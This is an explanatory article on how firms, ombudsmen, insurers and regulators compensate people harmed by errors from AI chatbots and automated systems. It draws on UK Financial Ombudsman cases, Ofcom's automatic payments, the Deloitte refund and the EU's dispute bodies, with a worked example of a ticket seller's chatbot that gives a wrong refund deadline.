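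The excuse that "our AI sometimes makes mistakes" could also backfire, because it leads customers to expect the problem to happen again, which makes them less forgiving. A specific explanation should work better if it is true. For example, Air Canada could have told Moffatt which instruction or document had produced the wrong refund rule and when the airline had changed it, although Moffatt would still have needed the refund.

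### People with no custom to withdraw

These studies mostly concern small losses, such as a late ride or a disappointing purchase. They measure satisfaction, ratings and spending, which matter to firms but do not show whether customers got back what they had lost. For example, a customer who lost $50 may be content with a $5 coupon and never learn that they were entitled to more. A service-recovery study would normally count that as a better result than a customer who recovers the full $50 but never returns, even though the second customer received better redress.

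The model behind the Uber experiment also shows who might get nothing. In it, a firm apologises or pays only if

π × (P₁ − P₀) > κ

Here π is the future profit from the customer, P₁ is the chance that they stay if the firm makes the gesture, P₀ is the chance that they stay without it, and κ is the cost of the gesture. If a $5 coupon raises the chance of staying by two percentage points, it pays for itself only if the customer will bring in more than $250 in future profit.

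For affected non-users, π is zero. The people whom Michigan's system wrongly accused of fraud, for example, could not take their unemployment claims to a competing agency. By this calculation, any payment to them is a loss, however serious the harm. Bad publicity, a regulator or a court can change that.

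## How much to pay, and whether people must claim it

Ombudsmen and regulators generally base compensation on the harm to the customer, regardless of how much the customer's future business is worth to the firm. UK schemes offer three models for AI errors: repaying the financial loss, adding a sum for distress and inconvenience, and paying a fixed amount without waiting for a claim.

An invented case shows how they differ. A ticket seller's chatbot tells customers they can cancel for a full refund until 7 days before an event, but the real deadline is 14 days. In one year, 10,000 people who ask before the real deadline trust the answer, cancel too late and lose $100 each. Another 2,000 ask after it and get the same wrong answer.

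### Repaying the loss

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service usually tells a firm to put the customer back where they would have been if nothing had gone wrong, according to its *Understanding compensation*. This can mean a refund or a step such as correcting a credit file. The ombudsman can award up to £445,000 for complaints that reached it from April 2025 about events since April 2019. It can add interest for the time the customer went without the money. The rate for complaints since January 2026 is the Bank of England's average base rate plus one percentage point, down from a flat 8%. A firm that pays an award late still owes 8% interest.

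A firm that makes a false statement has to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the statement, which can differ from what they were told to expect. DQ's *Ombudsman determination update* (2022) describes an Isle of Man case in which a pension scheme overstated a woman's early retirement benefits. The ombudsman accepted that she had relied on the quote and suffered as a result, but ruled that she should not be put in the position she would have been in if the quote had been correct.

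In the ticket case, the seller would therefore owe $100 to each of the 10,000 people who could have cancelled in time, or $1 million. At 4% annual interest, a six-month wait would add $2 to each payment. The 2,000 people who asked too late would get no refund, because a correct answer would not have saved their money. A rule that made the seller honor its chatbot's answer would refund all 12,000 people, for $1.2 million in total.

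It can be hard to show what someone would have done with the right information. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5899992*, a 2026 decision, an insurer had given two customers wrong information. It apologised, waived an extra premium and offered £75 for their "loss of expectation". The ombudsman thought this was enough, noting that one customer had no evidence that she could have found a cheaper policy elsewhere. Requiring such evidence for a $100 refund would defeat many valid claims. The ticket seller could instead presume that anyone who asked about the deadline and later tried to cancel would have met the real one.

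### Adding a sum for distress and inconvenience

A refund doesn't make up for weeks of worry or hours on the phone, so the Financial Ombudsman Service assesses these separately. In its decision *DRN 5489179*, Halifax had already refunded the extra interest it charged on a mortgage repaid one day late, so the ombudsman only had to consider the customer's distress and inconvenience. The bands below come from the service's *Understanding compensation for distress or inconvenience*, and the examples come from its published cases.

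| Typical award | Effect on the customer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apology or under £100 | Minimal, and the firm quickly puts it right | An insurer got a dog's age wrong |
| £100–£300 | Takes reasonable effort to sort out; lasts days or weeks | A bank closed the wrong twin's account: £300 |
| Over £300 to £750 | Considerable distress or a lot of extra effort, typically over weeks or months | A debt collector pursued the wrong man: £400 |
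| Over £750 to £1,500 | Substantial distress or serious disruption, often over many months | Halifax closed a customer's accounts by mistake: £800 |
| Over £1,500 to £5,000 | Sustained distress or severe disruption, typically for over a year | An insurer revealed a woman's address to her abusive ex-husband: £5,000 |
| Over £5,000 | The most extreme effects | A two-month repair took over a year and harmed a couple's health |

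The dog's owner, Ibrahim, wanted more than the apology and corrected renewal notice he got, but the Financial Ombudsman Service lists his case among those where an apology or a small award was enough. The twin, Geraldine, spent over two hours on the phone with her bank, which at first tried to blame her or her sister. Her phone bills showed she had also spent most of a day calling companies about missed payments. The bank offered £50, and the ombudsman raised it to £300.

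Firms sometimes misjudge the harm by much more. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *A consumer under difficult circumstances complains after insurer sends correspondence*, an insurer knew that Selina was hiding from a violent ex-husband, but it sent her new address to the home where he still lived. He threatened her for three months, and she had to move again. The insurer offered £200. The ombudsman recommended £5,000 plus the cost of the second move. We can't tell from these cases how often firms offer too little, because customers who accept a fair offer rarely go to an ombudsman. The debt collector offered the £400 itself, and the ombudsman service thought that amount was appropriate.

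Money may not undo the effects on a customer's record. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6226369*, Halifax gave its customer £600 to cover pending bills, £800 in compensation and a letter explaining that the missed payments were the bank's fault. An investigator considered this sufficient, although the customer said some creditors had still marked her as in default. Someone harmed by a false AI finding could need a similar letter.

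The amount depends on the customer's circumstances and actions as well as the mistake. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Compensation for distress or inconvenience*, a vulnerable customer may receive more, and a customer who could have limited the harm may receive less. The ombudsman treats lost wages as a financial loss but does not use anyone's hourly rate to value time spent on a complaint.

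In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5940602*, a customer used Halifax's support chat to try to dispute a £196 card payment. The chat closed without answering him and gave him wrong information the next day. The decision does not specify whether the chat was automated. Halifax offered £50 for these problems and another £80 after it mishandled his complaint. The ombudsman found the £130 total fair but did not make Halifax explain what had gone wrong with the chat.

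If the ticket seller used the same figures in dollars, most customers would get an apology with their refund. If 900 people had to write several times and received $75 each, and 100 spent weeks on the dispute and received $200 each, the additional cost would be $87,500. The seller could also give customers who asked late a small sum because they had expected a refund.

People who are not customers may get nothing under this model. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2026) describes a dispute in which a bank's letters wrongly listed someone's address as a mortgaged property. The bank offered £500 to an estate, but the ombudsman said it could not compensate the complainant for their own distress because they were not a direct customer. The same limit would exclude many people affected by AI systems they do not use.

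### Paying without a claim

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, runs a scheme that pays home broadband and landline customers automatically. The scheme is voluntary and was the first of its kind in the industry when it began in April 2019 (Ofcom, 2020). Its members include BT, Sky, Virgin Media and Vodafone. Ofcom raised the payments in line with inflation from 1 April (Ofcom, 2026).

| Failure | Payment |
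|---|---|
| Service still down two full working days after the customer reports it | £10.34 a day |
| Engineer misses an appointment or cancels with under 24 hours' notice | £32.31 |
| New service starts late | £6.46 a day |

If a customer's service returns five full days after the two working days are up, the customer receives six payments, or £62.04. According to Ofcom, the provider must credit the bill within 30 days of the repair. Customers have to report a fault to be compensated, but they don't have to do anything about a missed appointment or a late start. After 30 days of payments, a provider can give 30 days' notice that it will stop paying. It must then try to supply an alternative service, and the customer remains entitled to compensation if it cannot.

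Providers must usually pay even if a storm, a strike or another company caused the problem. They do not have to pay if the fault lies in the customer's home or the customer delays the repair. A similar rule for AI errors would stop a deployer from refusing payment because the developer's model caused the error.

At launch, customers were owed £8 for a day without service and £25 for a missed appointment. MoneySavingExpert (2019) reported that Ofcom expected payments of about £142 million a year. This forecast does not show how much customers have received.

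Ofcom's payments are fixed because a provider cannot know how much each household loses from a day offline. The ticket seller knows what every customer paid. If it gave a flat $30 to everyone who got the wrong answer, it would spend $360,000, leave 10,000 people $70 short and pay 2,000 people who lost nothing through the error. It would do better to refund each person's actual loss automatically, perhaps with a small fixed sum for the inconvenience.

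### Why claims alone undercharge the firm

Suppose the ticket seller pays only people who complain. If 5% of the 10,000 do so and half of them win, 250 people get their $100 back:

10,000 × $100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = $25,000

The seller pays $25,000 for $1 million of harm. To pay out the full $1 million, it would have to pay each winner 40 times their loss, because 1 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 40.

The low bill also weakens the seller's reason to prevent errors. Suppose $100,000 of extra testing would have caught the wrong deadline. Customers would have kept $1 million, but the seller would have saved only $25,000 in refunds and $15,000 in handling 500 complaints at $30 each. Unless it worried about its reputation, it would save money by skipping the tests.

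A support bot that deflects complaints makes this worse. If it halves the number of people who complain, refunds fall to $12,500 while the harm stays the same.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions, that 5% of people complain and that half of those win. If 20% complained and 80% of them won, the seller would pay $160,000 and the multiplier would be 6.25. Many people who have lost $100 may decide a complaint isn't worth the effort, and some will never realise the chatbot was wrong.

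Courts in some countries can award punitive damages, which economists have defended partly because many wrongdoers escape payment. But if a standing offer of 40 times the loss, or $4,000, raised the complaint rate from 5% to 50%, and half of those who complained still won, the seller would pay $10 million, ten times the harm. The offer would also attract claims from people who had lost nothing. Automatic refunds would cost the seller close to $1 million without giving anyone a windfall.

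### Which errors a firm can detect

To pay automatically, a firm needs records of the wrong answer, the person who received it, what they did next and how much they lost. It often has all four when the error concerns its own prices or rules and the customer is logged in.

| Error | What the firm's records can show | Suitable payment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fee, price or refund deadline, given to a logged-in customer | The error and usually the loss | Automatic refund |
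| Wrongful automated debt or penalty | The money taken, but not knock-on losses such as a missed rent payment | Automatic repayment, with claims for other losses |
| Wrong policy given to an anonymous visitor | The error, but not who relied on it | Public notice and claims |
| Bad medical or tax advice from a general chatbot | Perhaps the error, but rarely the harm | Individual claims |
| False accusation against a person | Often nothing until someone reports it | Individual claims |

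Michigan's unemployment agency could have repaid people automatically once its review found that the fraud findings against them were wrong, because it knew how much it had taken from each person. OpenAI had no comparable record of the harm ChatGPT's false bribery claim did to Brian Hood.

An AI model could search old chats for errors, but it would miss some and wrongly flag some correct chats. Suppose the ticket seller checks a million chats, 12,000 of which contain the wrong deadline. The model finds 90% of these, or 10,800, and wrongly flags 1% of the correct chats, or 9,880. Nearly half of the flagged chats would contain no error, and paying $100 for each of those would waste $988,000.

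The seller can avoid most of this waste by also checking its sales records and paying only customers who asked before the real deadline, cancelled after it and were refused a refund. If one in 200 of the wrongly flagged customers fits that pattern, the waste falls to about $4,900. Roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 people who lost money would get their payment without having to claim it, and the other 1,000 would still need a way to claim.

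A single customer's complaint could trigger the search, so the seller doesn't need to search constantly. Similarly, the time that counts towards payment for a broadband fault starts when the fault is reported.

A firm that must pay for every error it detects has a reason not to look for errors. A broadband customer knows when an engineer fails to arrive, but someone who misses a refund because of a chatbot may blame themselves. A regulator or auditor could therefore check a random sample of conversations, and the scheme could require a higher payment when an outsider discovers an error the firm should have detected.

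### False claims and careless customers

Some people will claim for losses they did not suffer. They can edit a screenshot, or coax a chatbot into promising a refund and then leave the coaxing out of their claim. The firm's logs are the best protection against both. Automatic payment leaves less room for fraud because the firm starts from its records, although people who hear about an error may ask the same question to qualify. The ticket seller could limit this by fixing the chatbot promptly, announcing the correct deadline and paying only for conversations that took place before the announcement.

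*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Insurers often deal with it by charging an *excess*, the first part of the loss, which the customer bears. UK banks can apply an excess of up to £100 when they reimburse people whom fraudsters tricked into making bank transfers.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6313313*, a scam victim argued that the excess was unfair because the bank had not shown him the term when he paid, and its staff had given him false assurances. Whatever the legal merits of his argument, an excess cannot make people more careful if they do not know about it beforehand.

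An excess makes even less sense for a chatbot's mistake about the company's own rules. A $100 excess would wipe out every refund in the ticket case, and the seller can check the answer much more easily than its customers can. It would be reasonable to refuse to pay someone who clearly knew the real deadline, for example because they had mentioned it in the chat.

### What companies have paid

Companies rarely publish the refunds and credits they give for AI errors, and settlements are often confidential, so public examples are few and probably unrepresentative. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt only after losing at the tribunal.

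A much larger refund went to the Australian government. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind penalties for welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's report cited nonexistent academic papers and contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, Paoli (2025) reported.

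The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has released papers that show how it secured the refund. In August 2025, a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns. These included references to two works that do not exist, as their supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, confirmed. Deloitte apologised to the department. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that AI tools it had used to format citations and summarise a legal case had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, and it said Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors.

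On 8 September, the department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. It argued that this payment depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte corrected the references and the summary of the case but stood by its findings. A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, which is about 22% of the original contract value.

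The refund was based on how the contract divided the price, not on the harm. The department kept a corrected report, so a full refund might have left it better off than if Deloitte had done the work properly. The department could also cite a condition on the last payment, which a customer who has paid in advance for a ticket or a chatbot subscription usually cannot do. In its letter, the department requested nothing for Burton Crawford, whose name appeared on the invented works.

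### Indemnities and insurance

A deployer that has to compensate many people may try to recover the money from the developer of its AI model. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other AI companies have offered business customers *indemnities* (promises to cover the customer's losses or legal costs), mainly against claims that AI output infringes copyright. A copyright indemnity would not help a ticket seller whose chatbot gave the wrong refund deadline. A large business may be able to negotiate broader protection, but AI companies' contracts usually cap their liability.

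The deployer may also have insurance. Ordinary business policies long covered some AI losses because they did not mention AI, which is known as "silent AI" coverage. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with hacking losses, which insurers covered without factoring them into premiums, until they began to exclude such losses and sell separate cyber policies.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists three:

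| Form | Harm it excludes when it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products cover |

One insurance form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for any personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Such injury normally includes defamation, so a business whose chatbot falsely accused someone of a crime could lose its cover for the lawsuit. Generative AI here means a machine-learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. That includes current chatbots but probably not a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which followed programmed rules.

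The exclusions matter less to the ticket seller, because general liability policies do not usually cover purely financial losses. It would more likely rely on errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional or technology services. Fenwick, a law firm, says such policies could cover liability for software errors. But Lucas (2026) warns in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through these policies too.

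It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the standard exclusions, but an insurer with permission might not add them to every policy. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputes. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that cyber, property and other policies may still cover some AI losses. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers are explicitly writing AI cover into their policies, while US insurers concentrate on exclusions.

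Insurers' main worry is that one AI error can affect thousands of people. Lyons gives the example of a faulty vision system that approves a whole production run of defective goods, and notes that insurers have little history to use in pricing such losses. The payout can also depend heavily on how the policy is worded. If the ticket seller must bear the first $500 of each claim, and each customer counts as a separate claim, the insurer pays nothing, because each customer lost only $100. If the seller instead bears the first $50,000 of each event, and the wrong deadline counts as one event, the insurer pays $950,000.

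Insurance can also create moral hazard for the firm, since a seller that bears only $50,000 of a $1 million loss has less reason to test its chatbot. Insurers can respond by charging careless firms more or by monitoring their systems. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a San Francisco start-up, Harbor, that raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk itself.

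A firm that wants to pay people automatically should speak to its insurer first. Liability policies commonly forbid a business to admit fault or pay claimants without the insurer's consent, so the ticket seller could lose its cover by promptly refunding 10,000 people. It could avoid this by agreeing with the insurer in advance which errors trigger payment and how much it will pay for each.

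## Financial and telecom ombudsman schemes, and an ombudsman for AI

If a firm refuses to compensate a customer, or offers less than the customer thinks is fair, the customer can sue. But suing over a few hundred pounds is slow and can cost more than the claim is worth, so some industries have an ombudsman scheme, which is free to the complainant and usually paid for by the firms. In the UK, customers can use such a scheme if a bank's chatbot misleads them, but no equivalent exists for people misled by ChatGPT.

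### How the Financial Ombudsman Service decides a complaint

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that she can take money out of a fixed-term savings account without a penalty. She does so, and the bank deducts £400. When she complains, the bank replies that the account terms mention the penalty.

If the bank rejects her complaint or does not answer within the usual eight weeks, she can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service. She has six months from the bank's final response to do this, and she doesn't need a lawyer.

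An investigator collects evidence from both sides, here mainly the chat log and the account terms, and tells them who should win and what the bank should do. If both accept this view, the case ends. If either disagrees, they can ask an ombudsman, a more senior decision-maker, to look at the case afresh and issue a final decision.

That decision binds the bank only if the customer accepts it by a set date. If she rejects it, she can still sue, but once she accepts it, she generally cannot sue for more money over the same complaint. The bank cannot appeal. It can seek judicial review, but the court would examine whether the ombudsman acted lawfully, not whether the court would have made the same decision.

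The ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable" in the circumstances, taking into account the law, the regulator's rules and guidance, industry codes and good practice at the time. This gives the customer more ways to argue her case than a court would. Jake Moffatt had to establish every element of negligent misrepresentation against Air Canada, whereas the savings customer has to persuade the ombudsman that the bank treated her unfairly. She could argue that the bank provided the chatbot to answer questions like hers. An ombudsman who agreed would probably tell the bank to return the £400, which is far below the service's £445,000 limit for recent complaints, and might also award compensation for distress.

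Firms pay for the service through an annual levy and a fee for each case. The fee is £650 after a firm's first three cases, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules*, and the firm owes it even if it wins. That gives the bank a strong reason to settle early. Suppose it thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Defending the case would cost it, on average,

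£650 + 0.3 × £400 = £770

Paying the customer £400 straight away would save the bank £250, even if it were certain to win. The fee therefore helps people with small but valid claims, but also people with weak ones.

### Caseload, outcomes and waiting times

Most of the figures below come from the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). The uphold rate, the share of decided complaints that the complainant wins in whole or in part, comes from the Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

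| Measure | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 305,918 | 214,872 |
| Cases resolved | 227,445 | 224,261 |
| Uphold rate | 34% | 30% |
| Resolved within three months | 42% | 46% |
| Cases waiting at the end of the year | 163,393 | 157,990 |
| Waiting cases over a year old | 4,698 | 1,883 |
| Cost per case | £1,029 | £1,175 |

The speed figures exclude complaints about motor finance commission, which lenders paid car dealers for arranging loans. The count of cases over a year old also excludes other cases that the service could not progress for legal or regulatory reasons.

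More recent figures show little change in demand. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 110,500 complaints between April and September 2026, including 74,900 about banking and credit and 25,800 about insurance, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). From April to June, it upheld 26% of complaints, or 30% excluding those about motor finance commission. It closed 51% of cases within three months of starting an investigation, up from 46% a year earlier.

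The uphold rate covers only complaints that reach the ombudsman, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of unhappy customers were right. The rate can be low because a bank handles complaints well and settles the strong ones itself. But if a bank rejects every complaint, customers with strong cases may give up before reaching the ombudsman. The rate also changes with the mix of cases. Motor finance complaints lowered it by four percentage points in one quarter.

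The waiting times also exclude the weeks in which the firm considers the complaint, so the customer's total wait is longer. If the savings customer's bank takes all eight weeks and the ombudsman service then takes three months, she waits about five months. In 2025/26, the service took longer than three months in more than half of cases and resolved 77% within six months. It is unclear whether the six-month figure was an improvement, because the annual report gives the previous year's as 72% on one page and 83% on another.

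Unresolved legal and regulatory questions cause the largest delay. Of the 157,990 cases waiting in March 2026, the service could not progress 92,956 for this reason, most of them about motor finance commission. A confident error in a widely used AI system could cause a similar backlog if thousands of complaints depended on the same undecided point of law.

### Claims firms, consistency and industry funding

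Anyone can complain to the service without help, but many people have used claims management companies or law firms that take a share of the award. Professional representatives brought 152,772 cases in 2024/25, half of the total. Complainants withdrew or abandoned almost half of that year's complaints about unaffordable lending, the vast majority of which came from representatives. Withdrawn and abandoned cases take up staff time and make everyone else wait longer.

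In April 2025, the service began charging professional representatives £250 for each case beyond their first ten in a financial year. Their cases fell to 51,253, about 24% of the total, although the annual report's summary gives 18%. By April to June 2026, representatives of all kinds, including family members, brought 10% of cases, according to International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter*.

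The fee cannot explain the whole drop, because the FCA had also paused motor finance complaints, many of which came through representatives. But the share of complaints withdrawn or abandoned also fell, from nearly a third to 19%, according to Credit Connect. An ombudsman for AI would need a similar charge from the start, because software can now write and submit thousands of complaints at very little cost.

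Firms complain more about consistency. The law firm MFMac (2026) argues that the "fair and reasonable" test gives the service wide discretion and lets it apply today's standards to old conduct. Ministers share part of this concern. A speaker introducing the government's reforms in the House of Lords said that in a "small but significant minority" of cases the service acts as a quasi-regulator, because its decisions in effect set minimum standards for firms (Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*).

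Since September 2025, the service has given caseworkers fixed sequences of questions, called decision frameworks, for investment scams, irresponsible lending on credit cards and claims under a consumer credit law. Staff say the frameworks make them faster and more confident. The service scores the quality of its own work at 94%, but only 59% of people who complained to it directly said they had confidence in the whole process. Some of that gap is unavoidable because people who lose are less likely to praise the service.

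Banks pay for the service, but this gives it little reason to favour them over consumers. Firms have to belong to it, cannot move to a rival and pay the same case fee whoever wins. They also have grounds to complain that the fee favours consumers, because it can push firms into paying claims they could have defeated.

### The 2026 reforms

The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which the government introduced in May 2026, would narrow the "fair and reasonable" test. If a firm has met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, as the FCA intended them, the ombudsman would have to find that it acted fairly and reasonably. Where the rules are ambiguous, the ombudsman would have to ask the FCA what they mean. The FCA would have 30 days to respond, according to the law firm Freshfields. Either party could ask for a referral to the FCA, but the ombudsman service would decide whether to make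 one.

The Bill would also stop most complaints about events more than ten years old and give the FCA new tools for problems that affect large numbers of people at once. The Bill was still going through Parliament when the Financial Ombudsman Service published its *Modernising Redress Factsheet August 2026* (2026). Firms would still have no formal right of appeal, which the law firm Osborne Clarke considers a material gap.

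Parallel Parliament also records an objection in the Lords that the new test "severely narrows the right to seek redress", because a firm could win by meeting the formal requirements even if it had behaved unfairly. Charles Herbert, a lawyer who broadly welcomes the reforms, warned in Professional Paraplanner's *King's Speech confirms financial services bill to modernise regulation* that they might push more consumers into court.

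For AI errors, the effect would depend on how the FCA's rules apply. Those rules already require a bank's communications to be clear, fair and not misleading, so the bank in the savings example would gain nothing from the new test. But if a lender tests its credit-scoring model properly, monitors it and keeps every required record, the model could still wrongly reject an applicant as a bad risk. An ombudsman can award compensation in that case under the current test, whereas under the new one the lender could argue that it had followed the rules, and the applicant would need to show that the rules required more.

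The service can make some changes without waiting for the Bill. Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026) reported in August that the service planned to widen its grounds for dismissing cases and to introduce a registration stage in autumn 2026, so that caseworkers receive only complaints that are ready to investigate. The service also intends to charge firms different fees depending on how far a case goes, and to consult on the amounts towards the end of 2026. A lower fee for cases that settle early would give firms less incentive to pay off hopeless claims, but still give them a reason to settle good ones.

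### How telecom schemes differ

The UK has two approved schemes for phone and broadband complaints, the Communications Ombudsman and CISAS, which is an adjudication scheme. Every provider that serves consumers or small businesses must belong to one of them but can choose which. In 2026 Ofcom cut the time customers must wait before taking an unresolved complaint to a scheme from eight weeks to six. They can do so sooner if the provider confirms in writing that it has nothing more to offer.

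When providers can choose between two ombudsman schemes, the schemes compete for members and have a commercial reason not to annoy them. The financial scheme avoids this risk. Ofcom limits it by approving and reviewing the telecom schemes, but a country designing a new system could create one body or let the customer choose.

Australia has a single Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which providers must join by law. Customers have to complain to their provider first. If that fails, the ombudsman usually sends the complaint back to the provider, which normally gets ten working days to settle it. Only unresolved complaints go on to conciliation, investigation and, if necessary, a binding decision. The ombudsman received 56,718 complaints in the year to June 2024, about one for every 480 people.

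Referring a neglected complaint back to the company puts it in front of someone there who knows that an outsider is watching. This would suit many chatbot errors, because a customer stuck in a loop with a support bot may only need an employee who reads the transcript and has permission to pay.

| Scheme | Who must take part | Wait before referral | Binding on the firm? | Usual limit on awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
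| Financial Ombudsman Service (UK) | Regulated financial firms | Normally eight weeks | Yes, if the complainant accepts | £445,000 |
| Approved telecom schemes (UK) | Phone and broadband providers | Six weeks | Yes, if the complainant accepts | £10,000 |
| Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman (Australia) | Phone and internet providers | No fixed wait after trying the provider | Yes, if the complainant accepts | A$100,000 |

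Telecom ombudsmen mostly deal with bills, faults and contracts, where both sides can check what the customer paid and when the service worked. Many errors by deployers' chatbots are just as simple to check. But a case about bad medical advice or a false statement about someone's past would take longer to resolve.

### Advice from a general-purpose chatbot

If the savings customer had instead asked ChatGPT about the penalty and got the same wrong answer, the bank would have done nothing wrong, so a complaint against it should fail. She could not take OpenAI to the Financial Ombudsman Service either. In evidence to the FCA in February 2026, the service wrote that financial "advice" from unregulated AI platforms falls outside its remit and that people may have to look for other routes. Citizens Advice, a UK charity, had already reported consumer protection problems among people who got such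 advice.

The difference comes from the *regulatory perimeter*, the boundary around the activities that a regulator's rules and complaint schemes cover. UK financial regulation follows the activity, not the type of company. The FCA asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change the sector by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026) explains in *AI and the future of retail financial services* that a technology firm or even a dentist would come under the FCA's rules if they carried out a regulated activity.

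Giving general information is usually not a regulated activity, but recommending a particular investment to a particular person usually is. A conversation can move from one to the other without anyone noticing. Someone might ask a chatbot how pensions work, mention their age and savings, and then ask whether to move everything into a named fund. Mills lists several legal questions these conversations raise, including where guidance turns into advice and when a general-purpose tool gives advice "by way of business", one of the tests for regulation.

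Many people don't know that formal routes to recourse don't cover financial advice from general-purpose AI tools. Mills found limited awareness of this, though around 26% of people trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. In April 2026, the FCA's researchers surveyed 5,026 consumers, describing someone who gets advice on investment options from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% correctly answered that this person had no formal route to recourse, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

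People who ask a general-purpose chatbot for financial advice may reasonably expect protection because they would have it in a very similar situation. The FCA holds a bank responsible for its chatbot even when another company supplies the AI, and a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's regulatory perimeter. To the customer, all three may look like the same text box that answers questions about money.

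Mills recommended that the FCA review the scale and effects of general-purpose models outside the perimeter, and finish within three to six months. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are. Mills also recommended monitoring how far consumers rely on AI and whether it harms them. This matters more as AI companies look for new sources of revenue, because a chatbot that earns a commission for sending users to a lender is doing something close to what a regulated broker does.

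The FCA has so far responded mainly by asking for warnings. Its chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, gave a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). EconoTimes reported that she asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their tools generate financial information or advice, but she set no deadline. It also reported that the FCA was taking six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work.

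The six months end on 6 January 2027, and as of early December 2026 there is no record of a result from the perimeter review. A disclaimer could correct the false belief that someone will help if things go wrong, but it would not give the savings customer anywhere to take her complaint.

### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Proposals for an independent body to help people harmed by technology predate ChatGPT. In *Regulating for Responsible Technology* (2018), the British think tank Doteveryone proposed an Office for Responsible Technology, which would have supported existing regulators, informed the public and helped people find redress for harm from digital services. Its remit was broader than that of an ombudsman for AI, and much of its work would have been improving other bodies' complaint systems.

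Ifejesu Ogunleye's *AI's Redress Problem*, published by the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022, argued that consumers harmed by AI lacked adequate ways to get redress. A year later, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended in *Regulating AI in the UK* that the government explore an AI ombudsman. The institute was concerned about gaps between regulators. Someone affected by an AI system's decision about their job, home or benefits may not know which regulator is responsible, and there may be none with the power to help.

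The proposals don't specify whether the body would refer each complaint to the right scheme or decide cases itself. A referral service is cheap and would help the many people who have a right they don't know about. But it couldn't help the savings customer who relied on ChatGPT, because no existing scheme would take that complaint.

The alternative is to extend existing schemes. Parliament could let the Financial Ombudsman Service handle complaints about financial answers from any large AI service, and let telecom schemes handle complaints about answers on phone contracts. Mills points to one possible tool, the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury regulate a specific activity without requiring companies that do it to obtain full authorisation. The government would also have to give those companies' customers access to the ombudsman.

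Extending existing ombudsman schemes to AI errors would put each complaint in front of people who know the subject. Users would also not have to decide whether the AI or the bank was at fault, since the same body could look at both. But there is no obvious scheme for a false answer about the law, a holiday or a neighbour's criminal record, and a single conversation can cover several subjects.

The Mills review notes that the UK has no dedicated AI regulator. Instead of an AI ombudsman, it recommends closer cooperation between regulators, with a forum of digital regulators looking at how AI affects redress and complaints. Cooperation could stop regulators from passing a complainant back and forth, but it cannot give them powers that none of them has now.

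### The EU's dispute bodies for online platforms

The European Union already has a system of outside review for large technology companies. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, people can ask an independent dispute body to review an online platform's decision about content, such as deleting a post, suspending an account, or leaving up something a user reported. National regulators certify the bodies, and the user chooses among them. A body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases.

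The platform pays most of the cost. The service must charge users nothing or only a small fee, and users who lose don't have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. At its launch, Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified in Ireland, charged platforms €95 per case and users €5, which they got back if they won. An average case costs the Financial Ombudsman Service far more, £1,175, but the work is very different. A financial complaint may involve years of correspondence and a calculation of loss, whereas deciding whether a post broke a platform's rules often requires only the post and the rules.

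According to the European Commission, the bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This suggests that outside review often changes the result, and that multinational companies can be brought into such a system without individual licences. The overturn rate is weak evidence of how often platforms are wrong overall, because people bring the decisions they think they can overturn.

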